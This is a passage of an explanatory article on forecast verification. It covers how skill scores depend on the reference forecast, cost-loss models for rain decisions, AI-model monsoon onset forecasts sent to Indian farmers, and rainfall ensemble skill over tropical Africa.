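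Zhang, in *Weather Forecasts*, independently compared about three years of forecasts with airport observations in 113 US cities. For highs one day ahead, the standard deviation of the errors was 4.3 °F in January and 3.4 °F in July. For lows, it was 6.9 °F and 3.8 °F. The errors also varied between cities, which Zhang attributed partly to some having more erratic weather. These results fit the claim that steadier weather goes with smaller errors. But Zhang did not group the cities by latitude or compare the forecasts with persistence, so the study does not test whether skill is lower in the tropics.

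### The errors of the simple forecasts

Simple algebra shows how well persistence and climatology should do in a given climate. Suppose that a station's temperature varies around its normal value for the time of year with variance s², and that the correlation between one day's departure from normal and the next day's is r. When r is near 1, warm days usually follow warm days, and when r is 0, today's departure doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

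Call today's departure x and tomorrow's y. The average of x² and the average of y² are both s², and the average of xy is rs². Now forecast that tomorrow's departure will be wx, where w is a fixed weight. Climatology ignores today's temperature, so its weight is 0. Persistence repeats today's temperature, so its weight is 1. The mean squared error is the average of (y − wx)², which is

s² − 2wrs² + w²s² = s²[(1 − r²) + (w − r)²].

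Only the last term depends on the weight, and it is zero when w = r. This gives the mean squared error of each method:

- Climatology: s²
- Persistence: 2(1 − r)s²
- Best linear combination of the two: (1 − r²)s²

The best combination predicts that tomorrow's departure from normal will be a fraction r of today's. If today is 3 °C warmer than normal and r is 0.3, it predicts that tomorrow will be 0.9 °C warmer than normal. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) derive the same rule in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* and note that it needs no training, only the average and the correlation.

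Persistence beats climatology only when r exceeds 0.5. If r is 0, persistence has twice the mean squared error of climatology, because its error includes today's random departure as well as tomorrow's. Its root mean squared error, measured in degrees, is then √2 times as large, or 41% larger. A guide by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) gives this as the level that persistence errors approach at long range.

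The persistence formula also applies to a weather model whose temperatures vary as much as the real ones. If the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal is c, the mean squared error is 2(1 − c)s². The model does worse than climatology when c is below 0.5, even if its forecasts contain some information. Multiplying each forecast departure by c pulls the forecast towards normal and lowers the error to (1 − c²)s². ECMWF regards such damping as good in a corrected forecast for the public but bad in the model itself, which should produce realistic weather.

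These formulas assume that climatology follows the seasons. *WeatherBench* (2020), a benchmark for data-driven weather models, lists errors for climatologies that do and do not. For pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, the root mean squared error was 1,075 for a single average over the whole year and 816 for a separate average for each calendar week. Persistence three days ahead had an error of 936, so it beat the whole-year average but lost to the weekly averages.

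### A worked example

In an invented example, a weather service forecasts temperature at a tropical station and a mid-latitude station. Temperature at the tropical station has a standard deviation of 1 °C and a day-to-day correlation of 0.3. At the mid-latitude station, the standard deviation is 5 °C and the correlation is 0.6. The forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.9 °C² at the tropical station and 4 °C² at the mid-latitude station.

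| | Tropical station | Mid-latitude station |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean squared error (°C²)** | | |
| Climatology | 1.00 | 25 |
| Persistence | 1.40 | 20 |
| Best combination | 0.91 | 16 |
| Weather service | 0.90 | 4 |
| **Skill of the weather service** | | |
| Against persistence | 36% | 80% |
| Against climatology | 10% | 84% |
| Against the best combination | 1% | 75% |

The tropical forecasts are more accurate, with a root mean squared error of about 0.95 °C, compared with 2 °C at the mid-latitude station. If the errors follow a bell curve, 92% of the tropical forecasts are within 3 °F of the observed temperature, compared with 60% of the mid-latitude ones. But the mid-latitude forecasts have more skill against all three references.

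Nearly all of the tropical service's apparent skill of 36% against persistence comes from the weakness of persistence as a reference. Climatology alone has a skill of 29% against persistence there (1 − 1/1.4 = 0.29), which a forecaster could get by issuing the normal temperature every day. The best combination has a skill of 35%.

The mid-latitude result is much less sensitive to the reference. Persistence beats climatology there one day ahead, but not two days ahead if the correlation falls by the same factor each day. The correlation is then 0.36, and persistence has an error of 32 compared with 25 for climatology. *WeatherBench* found a similar crossover between one and two days in its global data, using the weekly averages. ForecastWatch pools forecasts one to three days ahead, so persistence may often be the weaker reference even outside the tropics.

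The choice of reference can also change which of two places has the higher skill. At a hypothetical coastal station where warm and cool spells last a long time, temperature might have a standard deviation of 2 °C and a correlation of 0.9. Persistence would then have an error of 0.8, and the best combination would have an error of 0.76. Forecasts with an error of 0.6 would have a skill of 25% against persistence, lower than the tropical station's 36%, but 21% against the best combination, higher than the tropical station's 1%.

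The earlier proof about rankings doesn't rule this out, because each station has its own reference error. Switching the reference from persistence to the combination lowers that error by 35% at the tropical station but by only 5% at the coastal one.

### Choosing the reference

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, wrote that meteorologists generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate simple method. They had known for more than 30 years when climatology was more accurate than persistence, and that a linear combination of the two was more accurate than either. Murphy was surprised that this had so little effect on how they scored forecasts. He expected many published skill scores to fall if they adopted the combination as the reference.

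Many evaluations still use a weaker test. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), for example, defines useful skill as a smaller error than both persistence and climatology. At the tropical station, a forecast with a mean squared error of 0.95 would pass this test, although the combination has a smaller error of 0.91.

There is no obvious place to stop improving the reference, however. Voyant and colleagues tested six simple methods for forecasting solar radiation at Ajaccio in Corsica and four other sites. The best results came from an average of several methods and from a rule that uses two past observations instead of one. If evaluators kept adding information, the reference would eventually become a serious forecasting system, and beating it would no longer show the same thing. Voyant and colleagues therefore also require that a reference take no special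 knowledge to use. The combination of climatology and persistence meets that condition, since anyone with a few years of temperature records can calculate it. It is a much better reference than persistence alone for testing a claim that forecasters add something in the tropics.

### Does the user need skill?

Skill is useful because it separates the forecaster's contribution from the effect of weather that is easy to predict. An employer who paid forecasters by accuracy would reward those who happened to work in Honolulu. A weather service also needs to compare a new model with a simpler method to know whether the model was worth buying.

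But someone choosing where to hold an outdoor wedding cares about the forecast's accuracy, whether it comes from a supercomputer or from every day being much the same. The mid-latitude station has 75% skill against the combination, but its forecasts still miss by about twice as much as the tropical ones.

Landsea and Knaff (2000) describe a case in which users benefited from forecasts without skill. They compared predictions of the 1997–98 El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world, with those of a statistical model that combined climatology and persistence. At lead times of up to eight months, the predictions of El Niño itself were no better than the statistical model's, so Landsea and Knaff called them "not skillful". Yet national weather centres correctly predicted its effects half a year ahead, because El Niño events tend to last into the northern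 winter and peak then. People who prepared for those effects had good information, though the more elaborate models contributed little to it.

For someone deciding whether to pay for a forecast, the relevant comparison is with the best free alternative. Even a skill score based on that comparison can mislead, because it expresses the reduction in error as a proportion. If a user's losses grow with the square of the error, the saving depends on the absolute reduction in mean squared error. Compared with the best combination, the service reduces it by 0.01 square degrees at the tropical station and 12 at the mid-latitude one. Doubling the tropical skill from 1% to 2% would make almost no difference to users.

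Averages can hide how well a tropical forecast does on the few days when it matters most. ForecastWatch says that the value of meteorologists in places with steady weather is "quite low most of the time", but that people still need them when the weather varies or becomes extreme. Suppose a station has five one-day cool spells a year. Persistence misses the start and end of each, so it is wrong by 6 °C on 10 days. The weather service is wrong by 2 °C on those days, and both are wrong by 1 °C on the other 355.

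Both the service and persistence then have 97.3% of their forecasts within 3 °F, because a miss of 2 °C (3.6 °F) is still outside the limit. By ForecastWatch's measure of accuracy, the service is no better than persistence. But its mean squared error is 1.08, compared with 1.96 for persistence, which gives it a skill of 45%. For a farmer whose crops suffer in the cold, the 10 days may matter more than the other 355. To see the service's benefit on those days, one would have to look at them separately or use a score that gives large errors more weight.

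### Grading forecasters against past forecasters

For its 2026 awards, ForecastWatch introduced a grade from 0 to 100 that is a compromise between accuracy and skill. It compares a forecaster's error with the past errors of real forecasters, rather than with persistence, for the same kind of forecast, number of days ahead and region. A perfect forecast gets 100. An error that only 5% of past results matched or beat gets 92, the median past error gets 72, and an error that 90% matched or beat gets 40. Straight lines connect these points.

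Suppose these three errors were 1.5, 2.5 and 4 °F in one country. A forecaster with an average error of 2 °F, halfway between the first two, would get 82. In a country with steadier weather, the three errors might be 0.8, 1.2 and 2 °F, and a forecaster with an average error of 1.5 °F would get only 60. The grade therefore allows for how hard the weather is to forecast, as a skill score does. ForecastWatch shows the average error in degrees next to the grade, so users can see how accurate the forecasts were.

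Within one region, for one variable and one number of days ahead, a forecast with a smaller error never gets a lower grade. Comparisons between places are less reliable because ForecastWatch sets the scale by country and grades forecasts for a single US state on the national scale. Forecasters in Hawaii would therefore still benefit from the state's easily predicted weather. The grade also doesn't measure whether forecasting is worthwhile, so in a country where no weather service improved on persistence, a typical service would still get a grade of about 72.

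## Rain or no rain at a wet tropical station

Tropical temperatures often change so little that persistence is hard to beat. It can be easier to beat for rain, because even where rain falls on most days, today's weather may give little indication of whether tomorrow will be wet. Forecasting rain every day can then be right more often than persistence, but whether it is the better forecast depends on the score and the user.

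Researchers often describe daily rainfall with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of rain depends only on whether the day before was wet or dry. *A Markov chain probability model to describe wet and dry patterns* tested one on 60 years of records from Colombo, Sri Lanka. The model described the runs of wet and dry days satisfactorily, except for isolated single events.

*Analysis of wet and dry behavior of weather through Markov models* reports that Markov models forecast rain correctly about 72% of the time at three Sri Lankan stations. They predicted wet days much better in the wet season and dry days much better in the dry season, as one would expect of forecasts that lean towards the more common outcome. The 72% is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often it rained. If it rained on 72% of days, forecasting rain every day would also be right 72% of the time.

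This example uses an invented station to keep the arithmetic simple. Rain falls there on 70% of days overall, on 75% of days after a wet day, and on 58.3% of days after a dry one. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 days.

| | Rain tomorrow | No rain tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain today | 525 | 175 | 700 |
| No rain today | 175 | 125 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

### Scoring the simple forecasts

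"Always rain" and persistence are both yes-or-no forecasts. A third method gives a 75% chance of rain after a wet day and a 58.3% chance after a dry one. It is most naturally compared with climatology, which always gives 70%. To calculate a Brier score for the yes-or-no forecasts, one can treat "rain" as 100% and "no rain" as 0%.

| Forecast for tomorrow | Percent correct | Peirce score | Brier score |
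|---|---|---|---|
| Always rain | **70%** | 0 | 0.300 |
| Persistence | 65% | **0.167** | 0.350 |
| Constant 70% | – | – | 0.210 |
| 75% or 58.3%, from today's weather | – | – | **0.204** |

"Always rain" gets 70% of its forecasts correct, and persistence gets 65%. Both methods forecast rain after a wet day, so they differ only after the 300 dry days. On those occasions persistence forecasts no rain and is right 125 times, while "always rain" is right 175 times. Those 50 extra correct forecasts account for the whole difference in percent correct. Persistence would score higher only if more than half of dry days were followed by another dry day.

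The Peirce score reverses the order. Persistence correctly forecasts rain on 525 of the 700 wet days (0.75) and wrongly forecasts it on 175 of the 300 dry ones (0.583), so it scores the difference, 0.167. "Always rain" scores 0, as every constant forecast does. As with Finley's tornadoes, the best yes-or-no forecast under this score is "yes" whenever the probability is above the base rate, here 70%. The probability of rain is above 70% after a wet day and below it after a dry one, so persistence is the best forecast. Under percent correct, "always rain" is best because both probabilities are above the threshold of 50%.

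The formulas for temperature also give the Brier scores. If a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the correlation between one day and the next is 0.75 − 0.583 = 0.167. Climatology has a mean squared error of 0.21, persistence has 2 × (1 − 0.167) × 0.21 = 0.35, and the best combination of the two has (1 − 0.167²) × 0.21 = 0.204. This best combination is the forecast of 75% after a wet day and 58.3% after a dry day.

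Its skill against climatology is only 2.8%, because today's weather changes the probability so little. Day-to-day variation in the difference between the two Brier scores could easily hide a gain this small. It would take over 600 days of forecasts for the average gain to reach twice its standard error.

### The cost-loss model

The user's costs can determine which yes-or-no forecast is better. In the cost-loss model, a user can pay C to protect against rain, which prevents the entire loss L that rain would otherwise cause. Without protection, the expected loss is pL, where p is the probability of rain, so the user should protect whenever p is greater than C/L.

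At the wet station, a user has three sensible policies. Their average daily costs, as a share of L, are:

- Always protect: C/L
- Follow persistence: 0.7 × C/L + 0.175, because the user protects on 70% of days and unexpected rain falls on 17.5%
- Never protect: 0.7

Always protecting is cheaper than following persistence when 0.3 × C/L is less than 0.175, which means C/L is below 0.583, the chance of rain after a dry day. Following persistence is cheaper than never protecting when C/L is below 0.75, the chance of rain after a wet day.

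Suppose three growers dry cocoa beans in the open, and each loses $100 if rain soaks the beans. Covering them costs the first grower $40 a day, the second $65 and the third $90.

| Cost of covering | Always cover | Follow persistence | Never cover | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | **$40.00** | $45.50 | $70.00 | $28.00 |
| $65 | $65.00 | **$63.00** | $70.00 | $45.50 |
| $90 | $90.00 | $80.50 | **$70.00** | $63.00 |

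Each grower has a different best policy. The last column gives the cost of covering the beans only on days when it will rain. Nobody can do this, but it sets a lower limit on the cost.

Relative economic value puts these costs on a common scale. It is the money a forecast saves divided by the money a perfect forecast would save, with both savings measured against the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting. For the second grower, persistence saves $2 out of a possible $19.50, so its relative value is 0.10. For the first and third growers, the values are negative (−0.46 and −1.5) because following persistence costs them more than ignoring it. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* lists this measure among the usual ones for thunderstorm forecasts and credits it to Richardson (2000).

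### The users behind each score

Each of the three scores suits a certain kind of user. Percent correct suits someone who loses equally from misses and false alarms, which in this model means a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. If covering costs $50 and rain does $100 of damage when the grower hasn't covered, a false alarm wastes $50, and a miss loses a net $50 because the grower saved the cost of covering.

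The Peirce score suits someone whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. At the wet station, that is a grower who pays $70 to cover the beans. Always covering and never covering both cost this grower $70 a day, following persistence costs $66.50, and perfect forecasts would cost $49. Persistence therefore saves $3.50 of the $21 that perfect forecasts would save, which gives it a relative value of 0.167, the same as its Peirce score. For a user whose ratio equals the base rate, the two are equal at any station and for any yes-or-no forecast.

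The Brier score covers a whole population of users. *A User-Focused Approach* explains that it gives all decision thresholds equal weight, whereas the logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%. The equal weighting can be seen by taking L as 1 and assuming that users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is p and it stays dry, every user with a ratio below p has paid for unnecessary protection, and these costs add up to p²/2. If it rains, every user with a ratio above p has an avoidable loss, and these losses add up to (1 − p)²/2. Each total is half the Brier score for that forecast, so the users' average cost exceeds that of perfect forecasts by half the average Brier score.

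Replacing the constant 70% with the forecasts of 75% or 58.3% lowers the Brier score by 0.0058, a skill of 2.8%, so it saves users an average of 0.29% of L per day. Most users save nothing, because those with ratios below 0.583 or above 0.75 would do the same thing with either forecast. The grower with a ratio of 0.70 saves the most, $3.50 a day.

### Why probabilities serve more users

A forecaster who tells all three growers "75%" or "58.3%" lets each choose the best policy. The first sees that both numbers are above 40% and always covers the beans. The second covers them only when the forecast is 75%, and the third never covers them. Together they pay $40 + $63 + $70 = $173 a day.

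No yes-or-no forecast does as well if all three growers simply act on it. If the forecast is based on today's weather alone, it can follow only four rules. "Always rain" costs the growers $195 in total, persistence $189, "never rain" $210, and the reverse of persistence $216.

The growers could do better with persistence if they knew that rain follows a "no rain" forecast 58.3% of the time. They could then recover the probabilities and pay only $173. This works because there are only two probabilities to recover. Suppose a better forecaster gives probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% equally often, and two growers pay $55 and $75 to cover their beans. The first should cover at 70% and 90%, the second only at 90%, so if the forecaster says only "rain" or "no rain", any cutoff leaves at least one of them worse off than the probabilities would. If "rain" means 70% or more, the second grower can't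 tell the 70% days from the 90% days and pays an average of $66.67 instead of $65. If "rain" means only 90%, the first can't tell the 50% days from the 70% days and pays $55 instead of $53.33.

Forecasting offices often use such probability thresholds. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology issues thunderstorm outlooks with three categories, divided at about 10% and 30%. It also publishes daily thunderstorm probabilities, which forecasters adjust by hand. According to *A User-Focused Approach*, over most of the Australian tropics in summer, forecasters raise the thunderstorm probability to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain is above 34%, which adds a thunderstorm icon to the public forecast. This may help people who look only at the icon, but if the forecaster's real estimate was 15%, anyone who acts once the probability reaches 20% gets the wrong advice.

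### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent farmers text messages in five languages with the chances that the monsoon, the main rainy season, would begin locally in the coming weeks. The farmers had to decide when to plant. Many depend on the monsoon, and seeds sown after the first heavy rain may fail if a dry spell follows. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* gives the number of recipients as 38,845,214, in 13 states.

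*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that informed the choice of weather models. It compares six AI models with a leading physics-based model, ECMWF's IFS. The main test area was India's core monsoon zone, divided into about ten squares, each roughly 400 km wide.

Masiwal and colleagues first had to define the monsoon's onset. An established definition for farming puts it at the start of the first five-day wet spell with a typical amount of rain for the location, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Checking that condition would require a forecast extending a month beyond the onset, so they dropped it and counted the first such wet spell after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala in the far south. The date cutoff removed about 74% of the false starts.

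The reference forecast was climatology, based on onset dates from 1901 to 2024. Masiwal and colleagues scored twice-weekly forecasts from May until the rains arrived. Many evaluations start shortly before a known event, which leaves little chance for false alarms. An onset forecast for the next 15 days counted as a false alarm if it was more than three days off. For 16 to 30 days ahead, the limit was five days.

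From 2019 to 2024, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead had errors about two days smaller than climatology's. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most models did about as well as climatology or worse. No model was consistently best across regions and scores, and six seasons were too few to rank them definitively. Adding the years 1965–1978 made the models look more skilful, mainly because climatology's average error was about a day larger over the longer period.

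The final choice depended on more than scores. Masiwal and colleagues ruled out one model because they could not run it in real time and another because it needed about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models. A third had too little skill several weeks ahead, and a fourth sometimes forecast no onset at all during the summer. That left ECMWF's AIFS, which gives a single forecast, and Google's NeuralGCM, which produces an ensemble.

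The table gives their results for the 2025 season, before any statistical correction.

| | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–15 days ahead** | | | |
| Mean absolute error (days) | 6.0 | **2.3** | 2.5 |
| False alarm rate | 17.5% | **3.8%** | 8.2% |
| Miss rate | 39% | 18.5% | **17%** |
| **16–30 days ahead** | | | |
| Mean absolute error (days) | 6.0 | 6.8 | **4.9** |
| False alarm rate | **28.6%** | 34% | 29.9% |
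| Miss rate | 17.6% | 23.9% | **11.8%** |

Up to 15 days ahead, AIFS was better on two measures and NeuralGCM on the third. At longer range, NeuralGCM had the smallest error and the fewest misses, but climatology had slightly fewer false alarms. Masiwal and colleagues point out that farmers without savings might care most about false alarms, since they can lose the whole crop by planting too early. Such a farmer could reasonably have preferred climatology at that range.

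Whether NeuralGCM's probabilities over the full 30 days beat climatology depended on the score. Their skill against climatology was 4.7% with the Brier score and −1.3% with the ranked probability score. The Brier score treats each period separately. The ranked probability score uses running totals, so the penalty is smaller for being wrong by one period than by two. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the onset will come in week 2, and it comes in week 3. The Brier score, summed over the weeks, is 2, the same as if the forecaster had been certain of week 1. The ranked probability score is 1 for the week 2 forecast and 2 for the week 1 forecast.

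### What the farmers already knew

Climatology is a weak reference for an event that happens once a year. If the monsoon is late, the historical average still puts the onset in the past, while farmers can see that the rains haven't come. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) therefore built a second reference, "evolving expectations", in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. This reference takes the historical distribution of onset dates, removes the dates that have already passed without an onset, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

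In one area of southern India, the original climatology gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If the rains haven't started by then, the evolving reference gives 42% for that week. By these figures, onset comes after 26 June in about 21% of years (0.09 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.21).

If 42% is the true chance, the expected Brier score for that week is 0.244 for the evolving reference and 0.352 for the original climatology. A forecaster who only noticed the lack of rain would therefore have a skill of 31% against climatology, even though a farmer would learn nothing from the forecast.

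This stricter reference changed the assessment of the AI models. Aitken and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident and scored worse than evolving expectations. Even after they calibrated the model, evolving expectations still scored better on some measures at longer lead times. They concluded that the AI forecasts alone were not good enough to send to farmers more than a week ahead.

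The messages instead came from a blend of AIFS, NeuralGCM and evolving expectations. A statistical model combined the historical chance of onset in each of the next four weeks with the wettest five-day and driest ten-day periods that the two AI models predicted. It could give the AI rain forecasts more weight in the first week than in the fourth. It also gave less weight to a predicted wet spell at a time of year when it was likely to be a false start.

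Aitken and colleagues tested the blend on each year from 2000 to 2024 after fitting it to the other years. One week ahead, its Brier score was about 25% better than that of climatology and about 15% better than that of evolving expectations. Much of the apparent skill therefore came from information that farmers already had. Over all four weeks, the improvement on climatology was 5–10% with the Brier score and 20–25% with the ranked probability score.

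These figures may somewhat overstate the gains, because both AI models had trained on weather data from many of the same years. In a separate test on 1965–1978, the gains were smaller, and the blend beat evolving expectations up to three weeks ahead instead of four.

In 2025, the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend's skill against climatology was about 20% by the Brier score, well above the 2000–2024 figure. It was also about 20% by the ranked probability score, but that was no higher than usual. The blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, so its Brier skill rose because climatology was unusually inaccurate that season.

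Aitken and colleagues archived their forecasts publicly as they produced them and scored those versions, so they could not have adjusted them afterwards. But a single season is limited evidence, since the same stall affected much of the country at once. Seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts had already had their onset, by the farming definition, before the first message. The evaluation leaves out forecasts sent after the onset, which is a fair way to judge the model, but the forecasts came too late for farmers in those seven areas.

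More seasons should give a clearer picture. In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own weekly probability forecasts of monsoon onset for 3,196 local administrative areas called blocks (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*).

### Users who don't fit a cost-loss ratio

Few people have the single cost and single loss that the cost-loss model assumes. A farmer may have irrigation, drought-tolerant seed or a relative with a job in town, and the forecaster knows none of this. Many farmers are also risk-averse, so a loss that could ruin them matters more than its average cost suggests.

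Risk aversion alone is easy to include. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer can insure against drought. The farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought without insurance, or 81 and 16 with it. Insurance therefore lowers income by 19 in a normal year and raises it by 16 in a drought, so a farmer who cares only about average income should insure if the chance of drought is above 19/35, or 54%.

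Now suppose the farmer's well-being is the square root of income, so each extra unit of income matters less than the one before. Insurance then lowers well-being from 10 to 9 in a normal year and raises it from 0 to 4 in a drought. The threshold falls to 20%. The farmer still has a single threshold, but prices alone are not enough to calculate it.

If the forecast gives a 50% chance of drought in one year out of five and no chance in the others, the risk-averse farmer insures in the risky years. Average income falls slightly, from 90 to 89.7, but average well-being rises from 9 to 9.3. An evaluator who measured only income would conclude that the forecasts had left the farmer worse off.

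Other decisions don't reduce to one threshold. A farmer chooses among several crops, planting dates and amounts of fertilizer, and can revise the plan every week. The relative economic value at any one ratio is a poor measure of how useful a forecast is to that farmer. The case for probabilities still holds, and Aitken and colleagues base it on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Someone who has the full probabilities can always reduce them to a yes or no and act on that, so having them can't make the best available plan worse. This holds for any set of choices and any attitude to risk, as long as the probabilities are well calibrated and people understand them.

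Calibration isn't enough for people who take a forecast at face value and forget what they already knew. At the wet station, a constant 70% is perfectly calibrated. But if the grower who pays $65 to cover the beans had been following persistence, this forecast would lead them to cover the beans every day and pay $65 on average instead of $63. Aitken and colleagues therefore argue that a forecast should include the information its users already have, and they use evolving expectations both in the blend and as a reference.

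It is harder to measure how much a forecast helped. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and no flood comes, farmers who prepared will do worse than those who didn't, however many farmers a trial includes. Aitken and colleagues therefore suggest counting the people who changed their decisions. In telephone surveys after the 2025 forecasts, 31–52% of farmers in two states reported changing their planting plans, according to IANS. Under the assumptions of Aitken and colleagues, which include good calibration, a farmer who changes a decision because of a forecast can expect to benefit from the service. But a badly calibrated forecast could change just as many plans.

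## Rainfall over tropical Africa: weather models against past records

*Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall over northern tropical Africa* (Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues, 2017) compares nine ensembles from leading global weather models with records of how much rain fell at the same time of year in the past. The ensembles came from weather centres in Europe, Asia and the Americas. All nine did worse than the past records. After statistical correction, the best of them did slightly better than the records.

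The test covered the monsoon seasons (1 May to 15 October) of 2007–2014 in the West Sahel, the East Sahel and the wetter Guinea Coast to the south. Large, organized groups of thunderstorms bring most of the Sahel's rain.

### Past records as a forecast

The reference forecast is a probabilistic climatology. For rain at a station on 10 August 2012, it uses the 150 daily amounts recorded there on 8–12 August in the previous 30 years. If 60 of them are above 0.2 mm, the forecast chance of rain is 40%. The 150 amounts also form a full distribution, which the CRPS can score.

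Using five days from each year instead of one makes this reference harder to beat. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster estimates it from n independent past days, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n).

The 1/n is the penalty for estimating the chance from a limited sample. It adds 3.3% to the score with 30 values but only 0.7% with 150. The real benefit of the wider window is smaller because neighbouring days are not fully independent, but Vogel and colleagues found that it did improve the forecasts. Even a 2% difference matters here because the corrected models gained little more than that.

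### Results at the rain gauges

The observations came from 132 rain gauges, with about 21,000 daily readings per season. Vogel and colleagues looked most closely at the ensemble of the European centre ECMWF, which had 52 model runs. They corrected it with two statistical methods, both fitted to the previous 20 days of forecasts and observations in the region. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) turns the whole ensemble into a single smooth distribution. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) puts a separate distribution around each run and takes a weighted average of them.

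The table shows the scores for one-day rainfall. Lower is better.

| | Uncorrected ensemble | Past records | EMOS | BMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brier score, rain or no rain** | | | | |
| West Sahel | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.19 | **0.18** |
| East Sahel | 0.32 | **0.15** | **0.15** | **0.15** |
| Guinea Coast | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.23 | **0.22** |
| **CRPS (mm)** | | | | |
| West Sahel | 4.50 | 3.75 | 3.75 | **3.71** |
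| East Sahel | 2.63 | 2.08 | 2.15 | **2.07** |
| Guinea Coast | 6.99 | 5.28 | 5.25 | **5.20** |
| **Mean absolute error (mm)** | | | | |
| West Sahel | 5.36 | 4.60 | 4.65 | **4.58** |
| East Sahel | 3.13 | **2.38** | 2.45 | **2.38** |
| Guinea Coast | 8.39 | 6.57 | 6.60 | **6.53** |

The uncorrected ensemble did worse than past records on every score, in every region and in all eight seasons. Its Brier scores were worse than 0.25, the score for forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day.

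The main problem was that the model predicted too much rain. On the Guinea Coast, about 56% of the observations were lower than the lowest of the 52 runs. In a calibrated ensemble, that should happen about 2% of the time.

How poorly the ensemble does depends on the score. On the Guinea Coast, its skill against past records was −109% by the Brier score, −32% by the CRPS and −28% by absolute error. False drizzle worsens the Brier score, which measures forecasts of whether it will rain, much more than the CRPS, which measures forecasts of how much. Suppose all 52 runs predict 0.5 mm and the day stays dry. The forecast probability of rain is 100%, so the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but the CRPS is only 0.5 mm, small compared with the average of 7 mm.

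Correcting the forecasts removed most of the problem but left them with little skill. On the Guinea Coast, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) lowered the CRPS to 5.20 mm, compared with 5.28 mm for past records, which is a skill of 1.5%. It beat past records there in all eight seasons. If the two methods were equally good and the seasons independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, so the 0.08 mm improvement is probably real.

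The exact timing of a storm matters less over five days, but past records still had a better Brier score than the uncorrected ensemble on the Guinea Coast. The ensemble's score improved from 0.48 to 0.10, mainly because it nearly always rains there at some point in five days, while the score for past records improved from 0.23 to 0.08. In the West Sahel, the ensemble almost matched past records on absolute error (16.23 mm against 16.15 mm) but was 10% worse on the CRPS. Absolute error uses only the middle of the distribution, so it does not penalize an ensemble for being overconfident.

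The other eight ensembles had similar problems. After correction with BMA, the European, Korean, American and British ensembles were the best, with small positive skill in most seasons. A combination of seven ensembles did slightly better than any one of them.

### Which users would have gained

Vogel and colleagues also plotted the scores for rain or no rain in 2014 against the user's cost-loss ratio. These plots, called Murphy diagrams, show which users account for a good or bad Brier score. If one forecast's curve were lower everywhere, every user would be better off with it, and it would score better under any proper scoring rule.

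Most users would have done better with past records than with the uncorrected ensemble. The corrected forecasts would have been slightly better than past records, but only for some users.

Overconfidence hurts some users more than others. Suppose it rains only half the time when the forecast is 100%, and rain does $100 of damage to unprotected crops. A farmer who can protect the crops for $60 does so, when doing nothing would have cost $50 on average. A farmer who can protect them for $40 loses nothing from the overconfidence, because a forecast of 50% would have led to the same decision.

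### Was the comparison fair?

A gauge measures rain at one point, whereas a global model predicts an average over a grid box tens of kilometres wide. This difference alone can give a good model a poor score. Suppose it rains somewhere in a box on 80% of days, but the storms cover only half of the box, so any one gauge gets rain on 40% of days. A model that correctly forecasts a 100% or 0% chance of rain in the box every day would have a Brier score of 0.40 at the gauge. A constant forecast of 40%, based on the gauge's past records, would score 0.24, so the model's skill relative to those records would be −67%, even though its forecasts for the box were perfect.

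Statistical correction solves this problem. It would convert a forecast of rain into a 50% chance of rain at the gauge, improving the score to 0.20, for a skill of 17%. The poor scores of the uncorrected ensembles are therefore weak evidence that the models provided no useful information, and the small gains after correction are much stronger evidence.

Vogel and colleagues also avoided the mismatch between points and boxes by comparing the forecasts with satellite estimates averaged over boxes of three sizes. The uncorrected European ensemble still scored worse than past records at every size. The corrected ensemble scored better than past records in every region and season, and its advantage grew with box size. On the Guinea Coast, its CRPS skill was 4% for boxes of 0.25° and 11% for boxes of 5° by 2°, or roughly 550 by 220 km. The mismatch therefore explains part of the result, but even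 the larger gain is modest.

The satellite data, which come from the Tropical Rainfall Measuring Mission (TRMM), tend to miss light rain from shallow clouds, especially near coasts and mountains. A model that correctly predicted such rain would lose points for it. Past records and corrected forecasts have an advantage here because both use the same satellite data and share its errors. TRMM is also not fully independent of the gauges, since its producers adjust it to gauge readings every month. Still, the gauges and the satellite have different weaknesses, and corrected forecasts show little or no gain over past records when scored against either one.

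The corrected models would also have looked a little more useful against a climatology built from single calendar days, which is easier to beat. But anyone with the records can use a five-day window, so the stricter test is better. It may be too strict for a farmer far from any gauge, who has no 30-year record.

### The rest of the tropics

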